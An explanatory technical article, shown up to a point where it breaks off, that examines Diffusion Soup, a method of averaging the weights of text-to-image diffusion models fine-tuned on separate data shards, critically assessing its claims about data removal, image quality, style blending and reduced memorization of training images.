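# Diffusion Soup: Averaging Text-to-Image Models and Removing Training Data from Them

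## Separate training sets and averaged weights

Diffusion Soup is a way of building a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. Engineers divide their training images into parts, train one copy of the same starting model on each part, and then average the copies' weights, the numbers set by training. Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, all nine of them at Amazon, presented the method in *Diffusion Soup* at ECCV, a large computer-vision conference, in 2024. They claim that the averaged model makes better pictures than a model trained on all the images together, blends styles, and reproduces fewer training images. They also claim that its makers can remove a data source by averaging again without the copy trained on it.

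The idea began with the need to remove training data. A large model is trained on images from many owners, under terms that differ and can change, as when a licence lapses or an artist withdraws permission. Deleting the image files does not change the model, because they have already influenced its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining from scratch on the remaining images is sure to remove that influence, but it is very expensive for a large model.

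### Planning for removal

Stefano Soatto, the last-named author, had been publishing work on making neural networks forget since at least 2020. He is vice president for AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to *How to Control a Stochastic Agent with Stefano Soatto*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck.

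In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) survey the options for disgorgement, which they define as eliminating improperly used data together with its effects on any part of a model. They object to retraining because it is expensive and because even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently enough to break the systems built around the old one. Another option is to estimate what the unwanted data did to the weights and subtract it, but the estimates fail on large networks, and at best the method gives a probability that the influence is gone. Developers can also add noise during training so that no small group of images matters much (differential privacy), but nobody had shown that this works at the scale of the largest generative models.

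Diffusion Soup builds on a fourth option, compartmentalization, in which the developer splits the data into disjoint shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. In their survey, Achille and colleagues already mention averaging the sub-models, so that dropping one from the average removes its shard. The removal is exact because the remaining sub-models never trained on that shard. Smaller shards reduce the compute needed for removal, but they also weaken the sub-models and lower accuracy. Achille and colleagues also warn against giving each subject its own shard, because each sub-model would overfit to its subject and the combination would probably perform badly. Biggs and colleagues later sorted images by subject, with separate shards for animals, food and vehicles, so their results are directly relevant to this warning.

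Soatto's group had measured how sharding affects accuracy on an easier task, image classification. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) kept one large pretrained network frozen, trained small add-on modules called adapters on up to 256 shards, and averaged their outputs. It also introduced a "shard graph", which lets an adapter learn from the shards that its own shard points to. This improves accuracy, but removing an image then means retraining every adapter that was trained on it. Across seven datasets, a model trained without shards averaged 85.0% accuracy. SAFE reached 82.8% with 8 shards and 77.6% with 256, while an older method that shards at random fell to 63.3% with 256. The losses were worst on the images least like the pretraining data. On a dataset of car models, SAFE dropped from 75.7% to 36.2%. Pretraining apparently makes up for much of the accuracy lost to sharding,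 as long as it included similar images.

By the spring of 2024, AWS had not yet applied these methods to any commercial model, and Soatto told Semafor's *‘Disgorgement’* (2024) that it was "still early days". He said that a fix had to remove the information from the trained model and that "it's not just a matter of masking the result".

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

SAFE's adapters classify images. Generating images takes a different kind of network, and the argument for averaging weights depends on how that network works.

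A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, the software takes an image x₀ (in practice a compressed code for the image) and blends it with random noise ε:

xₜ = γₜx₀ + σₜε

The time t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. As t grows, γₜ shrinks and σₜ rises. The score, ∇ log p(xₜ), is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture at time t. It gives the direction in which to change the picture's values to make it more probable. When the original image is known, this direction is easy to compute because it points from the noisy picture back towards the original. The network takes the noisy picture, the time and the caption as input, and training adjusts its weights until its output matches that direction with the sign reversed. Many originals could lie behind the same noisy picture, so the network learns the average of their directions, which is the score of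 the whole dataset.

The software generates a picture by starting from pure noise and taking many small steps along the estimated score, with the user's prompt in place of a caption. Changing the score estimate therefore changes the pictures.

Fine-tuning takes a base checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that has finished its general training, and trains it further on a smaller and more selective set of images. Biggs and colleagues mostly started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly released model. Each run had 10,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth and took three hours on a server with eight A100 graphics processors. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a whole run can shift any one weight by only about 0.01. The fine-tuned copy stays close to its base, but its score now moves noise towards the new images.

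### The recipe

Write w₀ for the weights of the base checkpoint. Fine-tuning one copy on each of n shards gives n specialists with weights wᵢ = w₀ + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is everything that training on shard i changed. The soup is their weighted average:

w_soup = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

The coefficients kᵢ are positive and sum to 1. If a weight is 0.50 in the base checkpoint, 0.54 after training on animals, and 0.49 after training on vehicles, an equal soup of the two specialists sets it to 0.515. Because the coefficients sum to 1, the formula can also be written as w₀ + k₁Δ₁ + … + kₙΔₙ, where w₀ is the base checkpoint and Δᵢ is the change made by training specialist i. In an equal soup of nine specialists, each change is scaled to a ninth of its size, and only changes that several specialists share keep anything close to their full size. A soup therefore tends to be closer to the base checkpoint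 than the specialists are.

Choosing the coefficients requires some way of grading pictures, and Biggs and colleagues used three automatic ones:

- TIFA measures fit to the prompt. Software turns the prompt into questions (is there a dog? is it on the left?), a second model answers them by looking at the generated picture, and the score is the percentage of right answers. The prompts here were 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs.
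- Image Reward is the output of a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, taking in quality and harmlessness as well as fit to the prompt.
- CLIP score passes picture and prompt through a network called CLIP, which turns each into a list of numbers, and measures how closely the two lists align.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself scores 85.5, 0.30 and 0.259. Other neural networks produce all three scores, so a gain is a prediction of what viewers would say.

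The simplest soup is uniform, with every kᵢ equal to 1/n. Finding the best coefficients exactly is intractable because testing each candidate set requires generating and grading a new batch of pictures, so the paper adds two shortcuts. A greedy soup starts from the best single specialist and tries the others in order of their individual scores, keeping each one only if it improves the soup. A reverse greedy soup starts from the uniform soup and removes specialists, weakest first. With any of these methods, the coefficients stay the same for all prompts and denoising steps.

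Little of this practice was new. The name comes from "model soups", a 2022 technique in which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged image classifiers fine-tuned with different training settings. Hobbyists had been merging image models for about as long. Morrison's early 2024 article *model merging* cites a GitHub example from September 2022 and the many blends of Stable Diffusion variants that people made to suit their taste, most of them for anime. In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Biggs and colleagues called such methods "unexplored for diffusion models". They corrected this in the conference version, where they acknowledge that the AI art community "has long utilized weight averaging" and claim only to provide the first quantitative evidence that averaging improves fit to the prompt, reduces copying and mixes styles. The later description is fairer, because hobbyists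 had shown that merged models make attractive pictures but had seldom measured anything.

### Why averaging weights might work

A network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks could easily produce a bad one. Biggs and colleagues argue that averaging works here because fine-tuning keeps the specialist models in a region where the output is nearly linear in the weights.

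Let ε(w) be the network's output with weights w, for some fixed noisy picture, time and prompt. Let J be the table of derivatives at the base checkpoint, which records how much each output moves when each weight moves a little. For a small change Δᵢ, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

ε(w₀ + Δᵢ) ≈ ε(w₀) + JΔᵢ

The same approximation applies to the soup, whose total change is the weighted sum of the individual changes:

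ε(w_soup) ≈ ε(w₀) + J(k₁Δ₁ + … + kₙΔₙ)

Since the coefficients sum to 1, the right-hand side can be regrouped as a weighted sum of the terms ε(w₀) + JΔᵢ. Each of those is approximately the output of one specialist, so

ε(w_soup) ≈ k₁ε(w₁) + … + kₙε(wₙ)

The expression on the right is an ensemble, in which several models run side by side and their outputs are averaged at every step. If the approximation holds, one network can replace all n. The outputs are scores up to sign, so a soup also follows an average of the specialists' scores. From this the authors conclude that an equal soup samples images from the geometric mean of the specialists' distributions.

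The approximation's error comes from the terms the first-order formula leaves out. For example, if a network's output is the square of its single weight, specialists with weights 0.9 and 1.1 have an average weight of 1, which gives an output of 1, while their own outputs, 0.81 and 1.21, average 1.01. Specialists with weights −1 and 3 also have an average weight of 1, but their outputs average 5. In general, the leading error term grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Fine-tuning them briefly and gently from one shared starting point keeps that distance small.

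Diffusion Soup also offers a looser explanation, that gradient descent "enforces linearity" because each training step only adds an increment to the weights. This cannot be the reason, because every training run adds increments, including runs that produce weights that don't work at all when averaged. The argument needs the model's outputs to be close to linear in the weights, and adding increments does not ensure that.

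In an appendix, Biggs and colleagues describe averaging the public Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a second model of the same design, trained on Amazon's internal data from the same random initialisation. When prompted for an office with a couch, the two models made similar pictures, but the averaged model produced noise. This was one pair of models and one prompt, but averaging failed completely, which rules out the idea that a shared initialisation is enough. The models have to share a pretrained checkpoint. In Morrison's article, Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote an influential 2018 paper on weight averaging, explains that averaging works when the models lie around one region of low error, where it moves the result towards the middle. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint all explore the same region, while two full training runs have time to settle in different ones.

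Later work has made the condition more precise, though for networks that classify or represent images. *Diffusion Soup* treats the shared checkpoint as a yes-or-no requirement, while *When is Model Souping Tasty?* (2026) varies how much training the ingredients share. It covers more than 5,000 two-model soups of a standard image classifier, in which the two ingredients shared a single training run up to some point and were then trained separately. Models that had grown too different performed very badly when averaged, and models that were too similar gained nothing. Standard measures of similarity predicted fairly well which pairs would combine successfully. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) reports that soups can also combine models trained with four different self-supervised algorithms, which learn from unlabelled images, and that these soups were more accurate than any single ingredient. Both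 results fit the Taylor argument, which depends on how far apart the weights are, regardless of how training produced them. They also suggest that averaging in Diffusion Soup should eventually fail if the shards pull the specialists far apart or if fine-tuning lasts much longer.

### Soup against ensemble

The soup's practical advantage is that it takes less memory and time to run than an ensemble. If one model needs memory M and time T for a denoising step, an ensemble of n full models needs nM memory, and nT time if they run one after another. A soup needs only M and T, however many specialists are averaged. Biggs and colleagues regularly averaged five to nine specialists, but could fit an ensemble of only two in the memory of an A100. A soup doesn't reduce training time, because every specialist must still be fine-tuned, and nine three-hour runs occupy an eight-processor server for more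 than a day.

The models in an ensemble don't need to share a pretrained checkpoint, because ensembling averages their outputs rather than their weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) started each language model from its own random initialisation, and averaging the outputs still beat making a single model larger. They reduced the compute needed to run the ensemble by distillation, which trains one new model to imitate it. A single model distilled from eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. However, the new model has learned from every member, so an owner who has to remove one member's data must distil again.

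Biggs and colleagues tested how much quality is lost by using the method that needs less compute. They fine-tuned two models, each on a different set of attractive MSCOCO photographs, and combined the models with each method. They also trained a single model on both sets.

| Model | TIFA | Image Reward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85.5 | 0.30 | 0.259 |
| Specialist, first set | 86.5 | 0.53 | 0.263 |
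| Specialist, second set | 86.3 | 0.54 | 0.261 |
| Combined model | 86.0 | 0.40 | 0.261 |
| Soup | 86.7 | 0.60 | 0.263 |
| Ensemble | 87.3 | 0.64 | 0.263 |

Diffusion Soup describes the soup as within 1% of the ensemble on TIFA. This is true but makes the soup look better than it is, since the untouched base model is also within about 2% of the ensemble. The soup scores 0.2 TIFA points higher than the better specialist, while the ensemble scores 0.8 points higher. On Image Reward, the soup achieves a larger share of the ensemble's gain, 0.06 out of 0.10. The table gives no margins of error, so a difference of 0.2 may mean little.

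The comparison is also not a clean test of the Taylor argument, which predicts that a soup will match an ensemble with the same fixed coefficients. The ensemble in the table instead follows the group's earlier Compartmentalized Diffusion Models, in which a trained classifier computes coefficients that can change with the image and the denoising step. The ensemble's lead could come from these varying coefficients, from the error in the first-order approximation, or from both. An ensemble with both coefficients fixed at one half would have separated the two explanations, and it would have fit on the same hardware because it needs only two models.

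## Image quality and mixed styles

Beyond saving memory, Biggs and colleagues claim that a soup makes better images than a combined model, meaning one model fine-tuned on all the shards together. They explain this by saying that the combined model approximates a mixture of the shards' image distributions, while the soup approximates their geometric mean.

### The geometric mean and the mixture

Suppose only three images exist, A, B and C. One specialist produces them with probabilities (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and another with probabilities (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). The first usually makes A, the second usually makes C, and B is the second most likely image for both.

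A mixture is the weighted arithmetic mean of the distributions. With equal weights it is (0.405, 0.19, 0.405), the distribution you would get by tossing a coin to pick a specialist and using its output. A single model trained on pooled data is trained to match a mixture, because the pool contains every source's images in proportion.

The geometric mean takes the square root of the product of each image's two probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots are about 0.089 for A and C and 0.19 for B, which rescale to a distribution of about (0.24, 0.52, 0.24). B is now the most likely image, although neither specialist generated it often. One very small probability makes the whole product small, so an image gets a high probability only if it is reasonably likely under every specialist. With n specialists, the n-th root replaces the square root.

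Averaging scores leads to the geometric mean because logarithms turn products into sums:

(1/n)(∇ log p₁(x) + … + ∇ log pₙ(x)) = ∇ log (p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x))^(1/n)

The rescaling constant doesn't depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient. The mixture's score is also a weighted sum of the specialists' scores, but each specialist's weight is the probability that the current noisy picture came from its shard, so the weights change with the picture and the noise level. In an appendix, Biggs and colleagues show that a soup could in theory sample from the mixture, but the software would have to average the specialists' parameters again at every denoising step instead of using fixed coefficients.

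If the specialists have no images in common, the geometric mean does not exist. With probabilities (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every product is zero, so the products can't be rescaled to sum to 1. A diffusion sampler will still produce a picture, because Gaussian noise gives every noisy picture some probability under both models, so the averaged score is always defined. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023) came close to this case in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, when they averaged the outputs of a model trained on birds and one trained on cars. The pictures were distorted and had parts of both.

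### From averaged scores to pictures

Proposition 1 of *Diffusion Soup* formalizes the claim that a uniform soup samples from the geometric mean of its specialists' distributions. It assumes that each network has learned its shard's scores, that the Taylor approximation holds, and that the sampling procedure meets "certain conditions", which turn out to be important.

The identity above holds for clean images, but a sampler works on noisy ones. At each noise level, it needs the score of the distribution you get by taking the geometric mean of the specialists' distributions and then adding noise. The averaged score is instead the score of the distribution you get by adding noise to each specialist's distribution and then taking the geometric mean. These two distributions generally differ. A crude stand-in for noise is to replace the image half the time with one of the three chosen at random.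 Taking the geometric mean before adding this noise gives about (0.29, 0.42, 0.29), which makes B the most likely image. Adding the noise first gives about (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), which makes B the least likely.

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), whom Biggs and colleagues cite, had already made this point about products of distributions in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that, for bell curves centred on the same point, the two orders agree only if the original curves are all identical. They conclude that averaging scores at each step does not sample from the geometric mean.

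Biggs and colleagues partly concede this in their proof of Proposition 1. They note that their sequence of noisy distributions differs from the one that ordinary noising produces, but it still starts at pure noise and ends at the geometric mean. They then appeal to convergence results for Langevin sampling, a method that repeatedly moves a picture slightly along the score and adds a little fresh noise. Those results describe a sampler that keeps the same target distribution until its samples settle into it. An ordinary diffusion sampler lowers the noise level at every step, and its samples never settle. Du and colleagues warn that people also call the ordinary sampler Langevin, even though it has this fault.

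Their remedy is to run several Langevin steps at each noise level before moving to the next. On a two-dimensional test problem, this raised the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product from −6.47 to 1.79. An ordinary sampler with the same total number of steps reached only −2.92, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The more careful samplers can take five times as long, which would use up much of the time a soup saves.

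So Proposition 1 does not hold for the ordinary sampler, even if every network is perfect. The pictures can still be good. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, also combines scores in a way that does not produce the intended distribution, and it works well. The geometric mean is best read as a rough description of the pictures a soup tends to produce.

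### Soups against combined models

The main quality test used nine shards sorted by subject. For each subject, Biggs and colleagues retrieved the 10,000 images that CLIP matched best and kept those that an automatic aesthetic scorer rated above 6, which left about a thousand. They fine-tuned one specialist per shard and a combined model on all nine, then tested every model on the same MSCOCO captions. The table includes the two strongest specialists and the weakest on TIFA.

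| Model | TIFA | Image Reward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85.5 | 0.30 | 0.259 |
| Animals specialist | 86.0 | 0.41 | 0.256 |
| Electronics specialist | 85.9 | 0.42 | 0.260 |
| Clothes specialist | 85.0 | 0.35 | 0.256 |
| Combined model | 85.5 | 0.34 | 0.257 |
| Uniform soup | 86.2 | 0.45 | 0.260 |
| Reverse greedy soup | 86.3 | 0.43 | 0.260 |
| Greedy soup | 86.5 | 0.44 | 0.259 |

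All three soups beat every specialist and the combined model on TIFA and Image Reward. Achille and colleagues had warned that specialists trained on single subjects would probably combine badly, but that did not happen on these general prompts. Biggs and colleagues overstate the CLIP score result when they say the uniform soup beats all the specialists, because it ties with two of them at the printed precision. The greedy soup's extra 0.3 TIFA points are also somewhat suspect, because they describe only one set of test prompts and may have chosen the ingredients using the same prompts that produced the final score.

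The combined model is notably weak. Fine-tuning on all nine shards left its TIFA score the same as the base checkpoint's. In the second test, Biggs and colleagues started with the first set of photographs from the ensemble comparison and added four more sets one at a time, in decreasing order of aesthetic quality. The combined model fell from 86.5 TIFA and 0.53 Image Reward with one shard to 85.6 and 0.37 with all five, while the uniform soup rose from the same starting point to 86.8 and 0.59. The abstract presents the difference in Image Reward as a 59% improvement, but Image Reward can be negative, so a percentage of it means little.

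A combined model that gets worse with more data may be badly trained. In the nine-shard test, it was trained for 10,000 steps on all the images, while the nine specialists were trained for 10,000 steps each, or 90,000 in total. To check for this, Biggs and colleagues searched over learning rates and training lengths for the combined model. Training it for 80,000 steps at half the original learning rate raised its TIFA score from 85.5 to 85.9, which reduced the uniform soup's lead from 0.7 points to 0.3.

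At the reported speed, 80,000 steps would take about 24 hours on the eight-processor server, against 27 hours for the nine specialists. This is the fairer comparison, and it cuts the soup's advantage by more than half. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.3 could be chance. It also gives no Image Reward score for the tuned model, and the soup had its clearest lead on that measure.

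There is better evidence that soups tolerate long training. When Biggs and colleagues varied the training length, the soup beat its specialists and the equally trained combined model at every checkpoint. The individual models' scores dropped steeply after about 15,000 steps, while the soup's declined gradually. We would expect this if overfitting gives each specialist different errors and averaging shrinks them. This explanation doesn't require the geometric mean to be exactly right.

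The result also held for two other base models, though each was tested with only two aesthetic shards and only on TIFA. With SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the soup scored 85.7 and the combined model 85.5. With PixArt-α, which uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net design, the soup scored 88.1 and the combined model 87.4. The PixArt-α gain is more interesting because the combined model had improved on its base by only 0.2.

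### When the shards have little in common

Golatkar and colleagues, from the same Amazon group, had already found a setting in which plain averaging fails badly. They were testing Compartmentalized Diffusion Models, the kind of ensemble that Biggs and colleagues later compared with a soup. In one set of tests, the user asks for a class, such as a breed of pet, a species of bird or a model of car, and each shard holds images of different classes. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and a model trained without shards averaged 5.93 across the three datasets.

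| Way of combining the models | 2 shards | 4 shards | 8 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of outputs | 6.73 | 8.29 | 19.20 |
| One model chosen at random at each step | 5.69 | 6.73 | 8.36 |
| Average weighted by a classifier | 5.73 | 6.48 | 6.54 |

The classifier estimates which shard the noisy picture could have come from, so its weights approximate the ones that the mixture requires. When the shards cover different subjects, such as birds and cars, the weights start roughly equal and shift towards one model within the first ten steps. Plain averaging cannot adjust the weights in this way, so with eight shards, the seven models that never trained on the class the user asked for keep their full weight at every step. Even picking a model at random at each step worked much better than plain averaging.

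The damage was very uneven. Plain averaging of eight models matched the classifier on pets, at 9.54 against 9.53, but did much worse on cars, at 35.05 against 5.67. Dukler and colleagues' sharded classifiers also lost the most accuracy on car models.

A soup approximates a plain average of outputs, so these results are a concern for anyone souping specialists with little in common. But Golatkar and colleagues found no such penalty in text-to-image generation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on three MSCOCO subsets of about a thousand images, chosen by aesthetic score. Averaged over two sets of prompts, plain averaging of all three models scored 83.72 on TIFA, and classifier weighting scored 83.57. The base model scored 81.7, and a model fine-tuned on all of MSCOCO scored 81.1. The last comparison favors the specialists, because the single model was trained on a much larger and less selective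 set of images.

Two differences probably account for the contrast. First, the text-to-image shards were all everyday photographs from one collection, and every specialist started from a model that could already draw almost anything, so their distributions overlapped heavily. Second, FID gets worse when a model leaves out part of the variety in real images, whereas *Diffusion Soup* measures quality only with TIFA, Image Reward and CLIP score, which score each picture separately against its prompt. These three would not reveal a loss of variety, because a model that kept making the same few safe pictures for each prompt could still score well.

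Razafindralambo and colleagues give another reason not to expect averaging by itself to produce better pictures. They trained several diffusion models from different random starting weights, on the same data and without prompts, and averaged their scores. Averaging reliably improved the score estimates, as expected from theory, but seldom improved the images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, five averaged models had an FID of 4.98, worse than the single models' mean of 4.79. On photographs of faces, averaging four models improved the mean FID from 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single model had an FID of 21.7.

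They also trained five models on overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, leaving two of the ten classes out of each. Averaging the models' scores gave an FID of 7.13. Choosing one model at random for each picture, which samples from the mixture, gave 5.86, and models trained on the full dataset averaged 4.79. The results were worse with disjoint subsets. Their proposed explanation is that averaging concentrates on images that all the models can make and discards what only some have learned, as a geometric mean would. The gains in *Diffusion Soup* come from briefly fine-tuned models that follow prompts, so these results don't refute them, but they do suggest that the gains depend on the strong shared base and on how much the shards overlap.

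### Blending styles and keeping them

Concentrating on what the models have in common can also be useful for mixing styles. Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned one model on Pokémon pictures and another on FS-COCO, a dataset of freehand sketches of everyday scenes. For prompts such as "a man sleeping in a hammock", the soup of the two drew cartoon characters in black-and-white line art, although neither dataset contained such pictures. They also combined a model trained on Japanese woodblock prints (ukiyo-e) with one trained on Romantic paintings, both from the WikiArt collection, and combined the ukiyo-e model with the Pokémon model, with the sketch model, and with both at once.

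To measure how well the soup mixed styles, the researchers had a vision-language model describe the style of five random training images from each dataset, then computed the CLIP score between the description and the soup's pictures. They compared the soup with Textual Inversion, which leaves the image model unchanged and learns a new "word" that stands for a style. One version learned a single word from both datasets, and the other averaged two separately learned words.

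| Style described | Soup | One word for both | Average of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.163 |
| FS-COCO | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.184 |

The soup leads the better alternative by only 0.006 and 0.010, although that method adjusts far less of the model. The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a combined model fine-tuned on both datasets. Biggs and colleagues suggest that the soup blends styles because it samples from the geometric mean, and that a combined model would not blend them, but they leave this hypothesis for future work. The hypothesis is reasonable because a line drawing of a cartoon creature, like image B in the three-image example, is somewhat likely under both specialists and typical of neither. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the soup contains each specialist's changes at half strength and so might well draw something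 between the two styles.

Other users want a merged model to keep the abilities of both original models intact. Shah, Pokle and colleagues (2026), in *OptIMerge*, tested this at Google with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one model on four or five photographs of a particular subject, such as someone's corgi, and another on a single picture in a particular style, each with its own trigger phrase. Given either phrase, the merged model should reproduce that subject or style as faithfully as the separate model did.

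Over 16 pairs of subject and style, plain averaging reduced similarity to the subject's reference photographs from 0.82 to 0.58, and similarity to the style reference from 0.80 to 0.54. OptIMerge restored almost all of the loss, with scores of 0.82 and 0.78. It freezes the two specialist models and trains for 100 steps to learn how to align and mix them, with separate settings for different parts of the network. Unlike plain averaging, this requires training images.

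The specialist models here had probably also moved further from their base. Shah and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times that of Biggs and colleagues, for 600 steps, so by the same rough estimate as before, a weight could shift by 0.03 instead of 0.01. By the Taylor argument, averaging should work less well at that distance. Averaging also did poorly in their main experiments, on models that repair blurred or low-resolution photographs. Across three pairs of tasks, the plain average scored worse than joint training on 17 of 18 measurements.

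The corgi result is consistent with the Pokémon sketches because the two experiments have opposite goals. In the three-image example, a model that retains both abilities makes A when asked for A and C when asked for C, while a model that blends them makes B. Fixed coefficients suit blending because both sets of changes are always present and diluted. Retention requires the prompt to bring back one specialist's knowledge at full strength. Nobody knows how much of the specialists' knowledge survives in the nine-subject soup, because Biggs and colleagues graded it on general captions and did not report whether it draws animals as well as the animals specialist does.

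## Whether averaging prevents copying of training images

Diluting what each specialist learned could also reduce memorization, a model's reproduction of particular training images. Fine-tuning makes memorization more likely because the model sees a small set of images many times. In the abstract on the ECCV website, Biggs and colleagues write that a soup "offers copyright protection guarantees", but in the June 2024 version and the final paper they write "anti-memorization guarantees". These are different claims, because a model that satisfies a mathematical bound on memorization might still infringe copyright. A soup might also copy less in tests without satisfying any such bound.

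### Two soups of Pokémon models

Biggs and colleagues tested copying on the Pokémon pictures they had used for mixing styles. They split the pictures at random into two halves, fine-tuned a model on each half, and averaged the two models. Both fine-tuned models reproduced some of the training pictures, but in the example shown, the averaged model drew a new character in the same style. The researchers also averaged a model fine-tuned on all the Pokémon pictures with one that had not trained on them, the animals specialist from the nine-subject test.

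To look beyond single examples, they gave each model the captions from the Pokémon set and used CLIP to plot the distribution of distances between the generated pictures and the originals. The models trained on one half had peaks at low distances, which indicate near-copies. The distribution for their soup lay at considerably higher distances, meaning its pictures resembled the originals less, and the distribution for the soup with the animals specialist lay higher still.

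This is probably because models trained on the two halves both learn the style, so averaging them mostly preserves it, but halves whatever only one model learned, including any picture it memorized. The animals specialist shares little of what the other model learned from Pokémon, so averaging with it halves nearly all of that, including the style. Some of the extra distance may therefore come from pictures that look less like Pokémon in general. CLIP responds to subject and style, so it cannot distinguish this effect from a drop in copying.

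The paper reports neither a count of copied pictures nor an extraction test, in which researchers generate thousands of pictures and search the training set for near-duplicates. Its most serious omission is a control for weaker fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with those of the model fine-tuned on all the Pokémon pictures would halve the change made by fine-tuning and show how much copying that alone removes. This control needs no extra training. If it copied as little as the soups, training on separate shards would have added no protection, and anyone could get the same result by fine-tuning less.

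### Counting copies

*Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, also presented at ECCV 2024, reports the kind of counts that the Pokémon experiments lack. Its method trains one model per shard, averages the weights, and starts the next round of training from the average. It also skips images on which the network's error is abnormally low, a sign of memorization. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by moving often-skipped images to another shard and distorting images that were close to being skipped.

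The researchers trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and generated 65,536 pictures with each. They flagged a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was at most 0.4 times its average distance to the 50 nearest. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images and scored the similarity between each generated picture and its nearest training image. The table gives the 95th percentile of those scores to focus on the closest matches.

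| Training method | Copies flagged, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Similarity score, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 111 | 8.81 | 0.64 |
| Averaging only | 89 | 7.61 | 0.41 |
| Skipping only | 26 | 11.36 | 0.53 |
| Averaging and skipping | 14 | 8.34 | 0.37 |
| Extended method (2025) | 10 | 8.33 | 0.34 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the reduction in copying came from skipping. Averaging alone reduced the number of copies from 111 to 89, which could be chance, although the count under a looser threshold fell by a similar proportion, from 465 to 382. When the shards held different mixes of classes, averaging reduced the count under the stricter threshold further, to 69, but FID worsened to 12.5.

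The Stable Diffusion result is closer to Diffusion Soup and more favourable to it. Averaging alone cut the similarity score by about a third, more than skipping did, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. But this comparison lacks the same control. With eight shards, each model trains on an eighth of the data and takes about an eighth as many steps as a model trained on everything. The averaged model has therefore probably changed less from its base model, and shorter ordinary fine-tuning might have reduced copying too.

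Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, studied what merging removes from image classifiers. They fine-tuned copies of one network on eight tasks, scored the difficulty of every training image, and merged the copies. Over half of the images that a fine-tuned copy classified correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. They also trained 40 models per task, leaving out different images each time, to measure how much training on an image raised a model's confidence in its correct label. This measure of memorization rose from 0.21 after 256 steps to 0.45 after 2,048 for the hardest images, but never exceeded 0.01 for the easiest.

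Merging thus discards memorized examples disproportionately, as we would expect if averaging dilutes changes that only one specialist made. This may not apply to copying by image generators, because a generator might still be able to redraw an image whose label a classifier has forgotten. The two kinds of model also seem to memorize different images. Classifiers memorized unusual images, whereas those that Guan and colleagues most often skipped as likely to be memorized were simple and had close neighbours in the training set.

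### Near access-freeness

The mathematical claim depends on a definition called near access-freeness (NAF). Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, modelled it on two things that a plaintiff must prove in a US copyright case: that the defendant had access to the work, and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. They compare the real model with a "safe" model that trained without the work. For a prompt x, a model p is k-NAF if, for every protected work C,

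Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k

Δ measures, in bits, how far one distribution is from another, and Vyas and colleagues use two versions of it. Both use the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under p to its probability under the safe model. The maximum divergence is the largest value of this logarithm over all possible outputs, and the KL divergence is its average over p's outputs. A bound of k on the maximum divergence means that no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under p as under the safe model. If k is 3 and the safe model would produce something like C once in a billion attempts, the real model would do so at most eight times in a billion.

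Vyas and colleagues split the data in two and train one model on each half, because training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. If it appears in both halves, or was in the training data of the shared base checkpoint, neither model is safe, and the averaged model may still copy the work.

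They then combine the two models into one that stays close to both. For each output, they take the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities if they measure closeness by KL divergence, or the smaller probability if they use maximum divergence, and then rescale the results to sum to 1. In their simplest example, each model outputs its own protected work half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution that contains neither work. Both methods then give exactly the shared distribution, so the combined model never outputs either work.

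The three-image example from the previous section is less clear-cut. Let A be the protected work. Only the first specialist trained on A, so the second specialist, p₂, is the safe model.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, trained on A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| p₂, the safe model | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Equal mixture | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Geometric mean | 0.242 | 0.515 | 0.242 |
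| Rescaled minimum | 0.048 | 0.905 | 0.048 |

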